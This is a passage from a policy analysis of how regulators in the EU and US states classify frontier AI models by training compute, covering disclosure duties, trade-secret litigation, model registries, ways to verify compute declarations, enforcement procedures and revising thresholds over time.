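A compute total means little unless the authority knows how the developer counted it. The invented project described earlier had totals from 7.5 × 10²⁵ to 14.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on what the developer included. The authority also needs to know the uncertainty, because a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, plus or minus 20%, may have used as much as 1.08 × 10²⁶ and crossed the American threshold. The public mostly needs to know which duties apply, which only requires disclosing whether the model is above the relevant threshold.

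Companies that modify a model need slightly more information, because the EU's one-third rule can classify them as providers when the original model's total training compute is undisclosed. For example, a company might plan to add 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a systemic-risk model. The original developer could show that this is clearly below the trigger without revealing the total. It would only have to disclose that training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the trigger at 10²⁵ FLOP or more.

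Test conditions matter as much as the scores, and developers can publish both for ordinary skills such as mathematics. For weapons and hacking, developers should give the details only to the authority, because a list of the steps a model can help with would also be useful to an attacker.

A company that modifies a model can disclose the name of the base model while revealing little else, and customers then know whose work they are relying on. The company should tell the authority and the next company that modifies the model how much compute it added. Otherwise nobody can add up the contributions when several companies modify a model in turn.

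Spending is different because the authority can start from audited figures. A breakdown of a research budget would help competitors but not customers, so developers should disclose it only to the authority.

A regulator can apply a compute, capability or spending threshold without knowing which books or websites a model was trained on, although the amount of data does affect the compute total. Much of the legal dispute over disclosure is about which sources developers used.

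### A duty that starts before training ends

An authority can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists, so the developer has to report first. The trigger for that report has to be something the developer knows before training ends. Capability scores come too late, and revenue doesn't show that a particular model is coming. Planned compute is the best trigger, because developers have to plan their compute use before reserving tens of thousands of chips for months.

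Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition for the systemic-risk class "or it becomes known that it will be met". Suppose a developer fixes its compute budget on 15 February and so knows that its model will meet the condition. It trains the model for 90 days from 1 March, tests it for two months, and releases it on 30 July. Its notice is due by 1 March, the day training begins. If the duty started at release, the Commission would hear about the model 151 days later.

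A provider whose first estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its training compute. If it planned to use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later decides to add 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total will be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The two-week notification period starts when it makes that decision.

A provider gains little legally by not notifying the European Commission about a model. The Commission can still designate the model if it learns about it another way, and can fine the provider for failing to notify. The heavier duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider would also have been breaking those rules.

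The Commission still has to learn that a model exists. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. These are most useful for models that outsiders can already see. The AI Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, so the Commission may never learn of a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

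California's SB 53 also covers a company from the start of training, but the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) doesn't require the company to tell the state at that point. The company's public report is due only when it deploys the model.

Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which could alert the state to an unreleased model. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send them, so a smaller developer could train a frontier model for months without the state knowing.

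Neither system deals well with developers just below the threshold, because they file nothing. A lower threshold for reporting than for the other duties would help. With a 30% margin of error, a model estimated at more than about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP could exceed 10²⁶. If every developer that planned to use more than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP had to file its estimate, the authority would see all of those cases, and developers below 10²⁶ would have no other new duty.

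### What EU law requires

The notice to the Commission contains little beyond the compute estimate and the method used to produce it. The Commission must protect any trade secrets and other confidential business information it receives.

Providers that want to keep a model out of the systemic-risk class will usually disclose far more. The European Commission strongly advises them to disclose the architecture, the numbers of parameters and training examples, the training techniques, and how they selected and processed the data. This is sensible because the authority gets the more sensitive facts only when a provider wants an exception that depends on them.

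Every provider of a general-purpose AI model, with or without systemic risk, also has to write technical documentation and keep it up to date for as long as the model exists. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for it. Under Annex XI of the act, it must include the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the computing resources used to train it. The authorities can therefore get a compute figure for a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if they know about the model and ask.

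Companies that build on the model get a different set of documents, meant to help them understand its abilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the contents, which include the architecture and the number of parameters but not the training compute. So a company that modifies a model has no automatic right to the compute figure that the one-third rule depends on. Adding a minimum compute figure to Annex XII would solve most of that problem.

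Providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply either set of documents if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. This exemption is partly circular because it doesn't apply to systemic-risk models. For example, if DeepSeek-V4-Pro's licence and terms meet the conditions, whether its provider must document the training compute depends on whether that compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, which outsiders can't tell. The Commission can avoid this problem by using its separate power to request information.

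Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. It asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions. The office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for either class. Providers that haven't signed the EU's code of practice may receive more requests than signatories, because the office will know less about how they comply.

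The AI Act requires two disclosures to the public. Each provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training, on the Commission's template. The summary doesn't include training compute. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. The list can therefore identify the models in the class without including the figures used to classify them.

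### What the American states require

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The report doesn't have to include training compute, model size or training data.

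The report doesn't have to state that the model is a frontier model. Publishing a report implies it, but the law lets developers put the required information in a system card, which they often publish for models of any legal class. Unless the developer chooses to state the model's class, a reader can't tell from the card whether the law required it.

A developer that lied about its model's class might also escape the law's ban on false statements. AGORA's text of SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large frontier developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks. Neither prohibition clearly covers a false claim that a model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

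California's other disclosure law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems available to the public in California, including free ones, and covers releases back to 2022. It has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. Companies that substantially modify a system must also publish a summary.

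California's AB 2013 specifies 12 disclosure topics, which Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reproduces. They include the sources or owners of the data sets, the number and types of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The list doesn't include training compute.

A precise data count could still help outsiders estimate compute. Suppose an open model has 400 billion active parameters and its developer reports between 10 and 20 trillion tokens of training data. If the model saw each token once, the formula from earlier gives:

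6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.0 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.0 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The whole range is above the EU's threshold and below the American one. In practice, the summaries are much too broad for this. A "data point" may be a document or an image rather than a token, the law allows general ranges, and Popular AI notes that OpenAI's summary groups its data across all its systems.

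Unlike California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, as first passed by the legislature, did not require a transparency report, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025). Instead, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol before deployment, send it to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The amended act requires a public report like California's, and New York's regulator might use its rule-making power to ask for compute figures too. Illinois has a similar framework, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as inspired by California's.

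The next table shows who can see a model's training compute under the main European and Californian duties.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Does it include training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice for systemic-risk models | Commission, in confidence | Yes |
| EU technical documentation | Authorities, on request | Yes |
| EU information for companies building on a model | Those companies | No |
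| EU summary of training content | Public | No |
| SB 53 transparency report | Public | No |
| SB 53 summaries of internal-use risk | State, in confidence | No |
| AB 2013 summary of training data | Public | No |

None of these duties makes training compute public. The EU's regulator at least receives the compute figure on which the EU's threshold depends. California also uses compute to define its regulated class, but it doesn't routinely require developers to report that figure to anyone.

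### The case against disclosure

Developers object to disclosure mainly because of trade secrets, security and lawsuits. A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because a company has kept it secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, notes that trade secrets can cover nearly anything inside an AI company, including model architecture, training data, compute and knowledge of what doesn't work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a certain ability can qualify.

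These objections are much weaker for a compute total than for a description of training data. A total doesn't identify any copyrighted books, so it gives an author almost nothing to sue over. It also doesn't help a thief get into a data centre. It does reveal roughly how much compute a competitor would need to match the model, but not how to divide that compute between model size and training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same total, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as one with 200 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens. The total reveals more about an open-weight model, because anyone who can count its active parameters could estimate how many tokens it was trained on.

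The main court case is xAI's December 2025 suit against California over AB 2013, the state's training data disclosure law. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company, now called SpaceXAI, argues that the law compels it to speak, takes its property without compensation and is too vague.

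A federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law in March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found xAI's property claim too abstract. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard arguments on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

xAI's best argument is that even a partial list of sources could tell competitors which data to collect. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, replies that a company can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing how. He adds that it would be highly unusual for information as general as OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries to count as a trade secret. S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against surveillance, compares the summaries to ingredient labels.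 That comparison works for summaries as general as OpenAI's. It would work less well if California demanded much more detail, and one of the appeal judges asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends.

A ruling for xAI could affect much more than training data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that much depends on how strictly the judges apply the First Amendment's protection of speech. Under the strictest test, California would have to show that its law serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly designed to do so. A broad ruling on that basis could threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, though a lawyer who helped oppose the suit thinks the courts will probably side with California.

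Hattingh expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to be safer from legal challenge than AB 2013, partly because they concern mass deaths and billion-dollar damage and partly because they let developers withhold trade secrets. The trade secret exemption helps only against the argument that disclosure takes developers' property. It wouldn't protect those laws from a ruling that the state can't compel the speech at all.

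The exemption also has a drawback. Under SB 53, a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Hattingh criticised the draft state laws for lacking a procedure to contest redactions. He proposed that developers submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them. He also proposed that companies not be allowed to withhold a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk.

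A law that defines a class by compute could use a simpler rule that lets developers redact the total compute from public documents, but not the statement that the model is above or below the threshold. That would leave few disputes over redactions, since it's hard to see what a competitor would gain from the statement alone.

### Ways to disclose less

A developer can publish a range instead of an exact figure, but the limits of the range have to match the legal thresholds. The ranges "below 10²⁵", "10²⁵ to 10²⁶" and "above 10²⁶" show which rules apply in both Europe and the United States. A range from 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ is as wide as the middle one, but it doesn't show whether a model is above the American threshold. A developer whose margin of error crosses a threshold should have to say so and give the authority its exact estimate.

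A developer could state only whether the model is above or below the threshold. This reveals even less, and Anthropic's informal remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that it is practical. A legal version should name the threshold and the counting rule, and the law should explicitly penalise false statements.

**Confidential filing** suits the exact total, the counting method and dangerous test results. SB 53 already uses it for summaries of internal-use risk, which are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to them to staff with a specific need to know. Confidentiality removes most of the trade secret objection, because a secret that would lose its legal protection if published keeps it when a regulator reads it under a duty of confidence. Hattingh accepts that disclosure to regulators could plausibly serve some of the public interest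 behind AB 2013.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that companies control access to information about systems that affect everyone's online life, and that transparency laws let users make informed choices. This is a strong argument for telling people about training data and known risks, but a weaker one for telling them the exact compute total, which few users could act on.

**Delayed publication.** A developer could file its total in confidence and publish it a year or two later, when competitors would gain less from it. Outside estimators could then use the published totals to check how accurate their methods are for closed models, which matter most. Delay would protect the developer much less if it had to disclose training data, because a copyright owner can still sue a year later.

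The law has to set the delay before publication from the start. Hattingh describes *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a Supreme Court case in which Monsanto had given a federal agency data about its pesticides on a promise of secrecy. When a new law let the agency publish the data, the court ruled that this took Monsanto's property. The same law was valid for data that Monsanto submitted later without such a promise. If a state promises permanent secrecy for compute figures now, it may have to compensate developers to publish them in 2030.

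### Model registries

A registry would collect these filings in one place. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed in *AI Model Registries* that each country keep a central database of frontier models, and that developers register a model before deploying it publicly. They point out that governments already keep registries for many other products. Under the EU's chemicals rules, for example, a company must register any substance it makes or imports in amounts above one tonne a year. As with training compute, the company measures the quantity itself and must register on its own initiative.

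Developers would mostly give the registry information they already had, and would confirm or update it twice a year. To reduce the work, they could group models into families and keep full records only for the most capable ones. The government would keep the entries confidential and fine companies a percentage of their yearly turnover for failing to register. The registry would not license models or set safety standards.

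McKernon and colleagues want the registry to be minimal, but they list more information than classification requires. The list includes the number of parameters, the compute used in training and post-training, the amount, type and origin of the training data, the architecture, the hardware, test results, and the security measures that protect the model. The description of security measures would be the most useful item to a thief, and it doesn't help decide whether a model is above a threshold. A government could start with the items in this section's first table and ask for the rest from developers whose models turn out to be in the class.

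Registration before deployment is also late. It would miss models that a developer uses only internally, and the authority would learn about other models only after training had ended. Requiring an initial entry based on planned compute, then a full one before release, would fix this with little extra work.

The proposal's most useful idea is to require companies that use a frontier model to check that it is registered. A developer that didn't register would lose customers, and the government wouldn't have to find every omission itself. Customers would need to be able to look a model up, so the registry couldn't be completely confidential, but it could show only the model's name and class. Customers would also need to know whether an unlisted model was exempt or should have been registered, which is another reason to make developers just below the threshold file a declaration.

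The laws covered here have adopted only parts of this proposal. When it appeared in September 2024, Executive Order 14110 still required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP to the US government, but that duty ended with the order. The EU's AI Act now comes closest. The Commission gets a confidential record of systemic-risk models from developers' notices, earlier than McKernon and colleagues proposed, and the act's public list could serve as the proposed lookup. But the act's notification rule doesn't require customers to check the list before using a model. California collects safety summaries and incident reports, and SB 27 would add monthly reports on how the largest developers divide their compute, but the state would still lack a register of models that lists each one's training compute.

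## Checking declarations and deciding doubtful cases

Developers usually calculate the compute figures they file themselves, and regulators have little to compare them with. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary scheme all relied on self-reported compute. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed all its training runs. The paper didn't examine California's law, under which regulators don't routinely collect compute figures.

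In an open letter to EU leaders in November, campaign groups including the Future Society argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify both compute use and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Ways to check a compute figure

The table lists the main options, from least to most intrusive.

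| Means of checking | Does the evidence come from someone other than the developer? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts | Mostly | In use |
| Training logs and invoices | No | EU law allows the Commission to request them |
| Cloud providers' records | Yes, if the developer rents its chips | The records exist, but the US order that drew on them is revoked |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | EU reporting channel open |
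| Independent auditors | Partly | Voluntary audits, and experts the Commission may appoint |
| Measurement by the chips | Yes, if nobody can tamper with it | Proposed |

**Public facts**, such as known chip-hours, can show that a declared figure is implausible, but their coverage is limited. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could police an AI treaty, reports that Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the chips to an owner.

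Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and 289 days to perform 10²⁶, the American one. A developer could therefore cross the EU's threshold in about a month at a slightly smaller site that satellites might miss.

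**Training logs and invoices** come from the developer, but they are hard to falsify consistently. The software that assigns work to chips records when each job started and stopped and how many chips it used. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. That takes about 56 million chip-hours. If its invoices for the period cover 90 million, the developer has to explain the other 34 million. If all 90 million had gone into the model, the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the American threshold.

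The difference may be innocent, since companies also use chips to run experiments and serve customers. A regulator should be able to tell from the logs how the chips were used, unless somebody labelled part of the training run as an experiment. The regulator can also miss a second cluster if the developer doesn't hand over the invoices for it.

**Cloud providers' records** let a regulator check a developer's declaration against data the developer didn't produce. Providers already record chip types, chip-hours, networking and power for billing and fraud detection, and *Hardware-Level Governance* rates this source as ready to use. Under one proposal, providers would warn the authorities when a customer reaches a set fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If that fraction were half of the American threshold, the warning level would be about 35 million chip-hours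 on the assumptions above. Someone would also have to add up the records across providers, because a developer that bought 25 million chip-hours from each of three providers would trigger no warning, although its total of 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed the threshold.

Software can also recognise training from patterns of power and network use. In one set of tests, it did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, many of its flags would be wrong if training is rare. If 50 of 1,000 large workloads were training runs and the software classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

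**Whistleblowers** can reveal what the records don't show, such as a mislabelled run or a model that the company never declared. The AI Office has an open channel for their reports. But an engineer may know how long a cluster ran without knowing which compute counts under the law, so a tip is better treated as a reason to request specific logs than as proof. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report violations, chiefly those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. This may exclude the people who run the cluster, who know most about compute.

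**Independent auditors** can combine all of this evidence. Brundage and colleagues want them to see governance records and interview staff, as well as check the training and compute records. Only part of the audit team would see the most sensitive material, and only on the company's premises. An auditor with that access could recalculate a compute total under the EU's counting rule and under a state's. At present, developers that grant access to non-public information usually do so by private contract, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry.

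An auditor could also rerun part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, and the auditor would choose two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them and compare the result with the later copy. This tests whether the declared run produced the model, but it doesn't reveal a run the developer never declared. Three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such reruns, while seven include on-site inspectors.

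**Chips could count operations** as they happen. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but they are designed for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its software. They might be adequate for checking a cooperative developer. A tamper-proof version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so if work began in April 2026, it would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest. The counter would measure only how much a chip had calculated, so the regulator would still need records to tell which model the work was for.

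For the next few years, a regulator will mostly check declarations by comparing documents. Logs that match a cloud provider's bills are good evidence. A developer that owns its chips has no such bills, so the regulator should ask it more questions.

### What the European Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its most useful power for checking compute, and also its mildest, is the power to request information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it may ask a provider for its documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance, which would include logs and invoices. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

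If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this for two purposes, to check a provider's compliance or to investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model. The second purpose applies only if the model is in the systemic-risk class, so in a doubtful case the office would have to rely on the first and show that it had already requested the information.

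The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It may appoint outside experts, after checking their ties to AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

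Access to a model's weights helps more in a dispute about capability than in one about compute. An evaluator with the weights can count parameters and test what the model can do. But the weights don't show how many tokens the model was trained on or how many synthetic samples the developer discarded, so the Commission still depends on documents to establish total compute.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can order a provider to meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. This requires both a risk of serious damage and evidence of an apparent infringement, so the Commission cannot use the emergency power because of doubt about a model's class alone.

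Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Withholding information or giving a false answer is a separate offence, so the Commission can fine a company for refusing to state its compute without first proving whether the model exceeds the threshold.

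Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response, which is limited to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete or misleading information. Together, these rules mean that a provider can still be fined for a false compute figure long after the model is obsolete.

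Reports of how the Commission has used these powers describe no dispute over a model's class. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission used its August requests to ask leading developers how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. The requests may have included a question about compute that the press did not report, since they were based on the assumption that providers had already checked the criteria for the systemic-risk class.

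The Commission may not have the staff for many such disputes. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, about one for each company that received the copyright questions. Outside experts can help, and reconciling invoices is easier to delegate than testing a model for dangerous abilities.

### What California can do

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of annual turnover. The penalty also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that wrongly treats itself as outside the law risks much less. The law's ban on false statements doesn't clearly cover a false claim about training compute. The attorney general would therefore probably have to sue over a missing document,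 such as a transparency report, and prove that the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

California's 2026 laws, SB 813 on independent verifiers and AB 1405 on auditors, address a shortage of trustworthy auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for accreditation because an audit is of little use if nobody can tell a good auditor from one that favors the developer. But trustworthy auditors can help classify models only if developers near the threshold must show them their compute records, which SB 53 does not require.

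The two systems differ most when a developer says nothing. The Commission can demand an answer and fine the developer for withholding it, whereas California would have to build its case from outside evidence or use the attorney general's general investigative powers.

### A procedure for a doubtful model

Outsiders put the training compute of the invented model from the earlier section on estimates between 7.8 × 10²⁵ and 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives an 89% chance that it is above the American threshold. In this example, leaving a frontier model out of the class costs the public $10 million a year in extra risk, and wrongly including a smaller model costs its developer $2 million a year in unnecessary work. Both costs are invented, and nobody knows the first even roughly, but a regulator that picks a rule is implicitly making some assumption about them.

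On the estimate alone, leaving the model out has an expected cost of 0.89 × $10 million, or $8.9 million a year, while including it has an expected cost of 0.11 × $2 million, or $220,000. The regulator should include the model unless it thinks wrongful inclusion is more than eight times as costly as wrongful omission.

The regulator should ask the developer first. An answer that settled the matter would save the $220,000 a year, far more than a letter costs. The letter should include the estimate and its assumptions, so that the developer can correct any that are wrong, and should request the total, the counting method, the margin of error and the supporting logs.

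Three weeks is a reasonable deadline for records that a developer needs for its own planning. The EU's procedural rules allow the Commission to extend a deadline if the provider asks in time and gives reasons, and a state could copy that rule. In practice the EU's process can be slower. Euractiv reports that a company that doesn't answer a request gets a second one, and risks a fine only after that.

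**Provisional classification.** If the developer does not respond within the three weeks, the regulator provisionally places the model in the class. The developer should immediately take on duties that it can later drop, such as reporting incidents and guarding the weights, but anything irreversible, such as publishing a document that contains trade secrets, should wait for a final decision.

Once the regulator has shown reasonable grounds to believe that a model reaches the threshold, the developer should have to prove that it doesn't, because the developer has the training logs. The developer should succeed only if the whole margin of error of its estimate is below the threshold. To impose a fine, however, the regulator should have to prove the violation.

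Two weeks after the deadline, the developer replies that half of the chips in the estimate were doing other work. If so, the chance that the model is above the threshold falls to 50%. The expected cost is now $5 million for leaving the model out of the class and $1 million for keeping it in, so it stays in while an auditor compares the logs with the invoices. The auditor finds that training the model took 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, give or take 5%. Even the top of that range, 9.9 × 10²⁵, is below the threshold, so the model leaves the class. If it was in the class for three months, wrongly including it cost the developer about $500,000.

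A developer should be able to appeal an adverse decision to someone other than the official who made it, and then to a court. In the EU, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Once the European Commission has designated a model, *Article 52* lets the provider request reassessment only after six months and with new evidence. That delay makes sense for arguments about capability, which a provider could otherwise repeat with every new benchmark, but less sense for a compute log that an auditor could check in a few weeks.

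### When the developer stays silent

The AI Act's rebuttable presumption doesn't solve the problem of silence. It applies to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission has to establish the compute before the provider has anything to rebut. A law that expects secrecy needs a default for the compute figure too, and there are three candidates:

- **Out.** The model stays outside the class unless the regulator proves that it belongs there.
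- **In.** The model enters the class at the deadline and stays, whatever the developer produces afterwards.
- **In until shown otherwise.** The model enters at the deadline and leaves when the developer proves that it is below the threshold.

In this example, 100 developers are in the position described above, and 89 of them have a model over the threshold. Under "out", none has a reason to answer, because the 89 avoid the duties by staying silent and the other 11 are exempt anyway. Under either form of "in", the 11 can avoid the duties by replying. We assume that four in five of the 11 reply on time, that the rest could produce their records three months late, and that all 89 developers over the threshold stay silent.

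| Default | Wrongly out | Wrongly in | Cost of the errors in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 89 | 0 | $890 million |
| In | 0 | 2.2 | $4.4 million |
| In until shown otherwise | 0 | 2.2, for three months | $1.1 million |

The default also affects what can be inferred from a developer's silence. Under "out", the chance that a silent developer's model is above the threshold stays at 89%. Under the other two defaults, most developers with models below the threshold have disclosed details, so the chance for one that stays silent rises to 89 in 91.2, or about 98%.

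"In until shown otherwise" is the best of the three rules. "In" gives developers the strongest reason to meet the deadline, because missing it is final, but once they have missed it, they have no reason to disclose anything. It also keeps harmless models in the class just because a reply was late. "In until shown otherwise" still gives developers a reason to disclose after the deadline. Some will delay because they can, but a fine for late replies, which the EU already has the power to impose, deals with that.

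A presumption that a model is above the threshold should require a minimum level of evidence, or a regulator could put the burden of proof on any developer it liked. If the assumed losses are 2 for wrongly including a model and 10 for wrongly excluding one, including it has the lower expected loss whenever its chance of being above the threshold exceeds 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or about 17%, even if the developer never answers. GPT-5 would meet that minimum, with a 42% chance of exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP on the published estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 5%, would not, so a regulator should write to its developer without presuming that the model is above the threshold.

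A default has little force against a foreign developer that ignores the letter and has already published its weights. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

No default makes a developer above the threshold tell the truth. Under "in until shown otherwise", it gains nothing by staying silent but could still escape regulation by filing a false figure. If nine of the 89 did so and nobody checked, the cost would be $90 million a year, about 27 times the difference in cost between the two "in" rules. But a false figure is easier to punish than silence, because it leaves a signed document that logs, invoices or a former employee's testimony could show to be false.

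## Revising the definition as models change

A compute threshold goes out of date even if every developer reports honestly. Developers use more compute for training each year, so more models exceed a fixed threshold. Training methods also improve, so a model below the threshold can do what once required more compute.

### How fast compute and efficiency grow

The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At that rate, it takes 19 months to grow tenfold, the same factor that separates the EU and American thresholds.

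Training compute for the largest models seems to have grown more slowly lately. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. On the long-run trend, the largest model of September 2026 would have used about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the highest published estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, is a fifth of that. Some developer may have trained a larger model that nobody has estimated, but a slowdown would fit the supply of chips. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI's Josh You finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than that only while developers give training runs a larger share of the chips or let them run for longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still projected that the largest models of 2030 were on course to use 1,000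 times as much compute as the largest of 2025, which is about fourfold growth each year.

Estimates of efficiency gains vary far more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites studies in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. The table applies several rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

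| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (doubling every 16 months) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 years |
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe. It implies that a model could match today's frontier abilities with less than a hundredth of the training compute of the smallest of the eight models in the European Commission's sample. A rate that holds for a year or between two large models may not hold for three years or for small models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his illustration, which uses made-up numbers, a sparse design makes training 1.1 times as efficient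 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The yearly efficiency rate is hard to determine by experiment because testing improvements at full scale costs too much. *Training Compute Thresholds* adds that breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly, and asks whether regulators could pay for experiments that remove one improvement at a time to measure how much each contributes. Until someone runs these experiments, a legislature would be unwise to write a yearly rate into a statute.

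The two trends also require opposite corrections. Suppose a legislature wants its 2029 threshold to cover what 10²⁶ covers in 2026. If efficiency doubles each year, it has to divide the threshold by eight, to 1.25 × 10²⁵, to keep covering the same abilities. But to keep covering models equally close to the largest one, it has to multiply the threshold by about 80, to 8 × 10²⁷, if the long-run trend in compute continues. The second threshold is more than 600 times the first.

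### Forecasts and counts

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* forecast how many models each class would contain. It first projected each year's largest training run from spending, chip performance and run length. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest much as they had been in the past, adjusting for how many developers keep up with the leader. Grok 3 was the first model in its data above 10²⁶.

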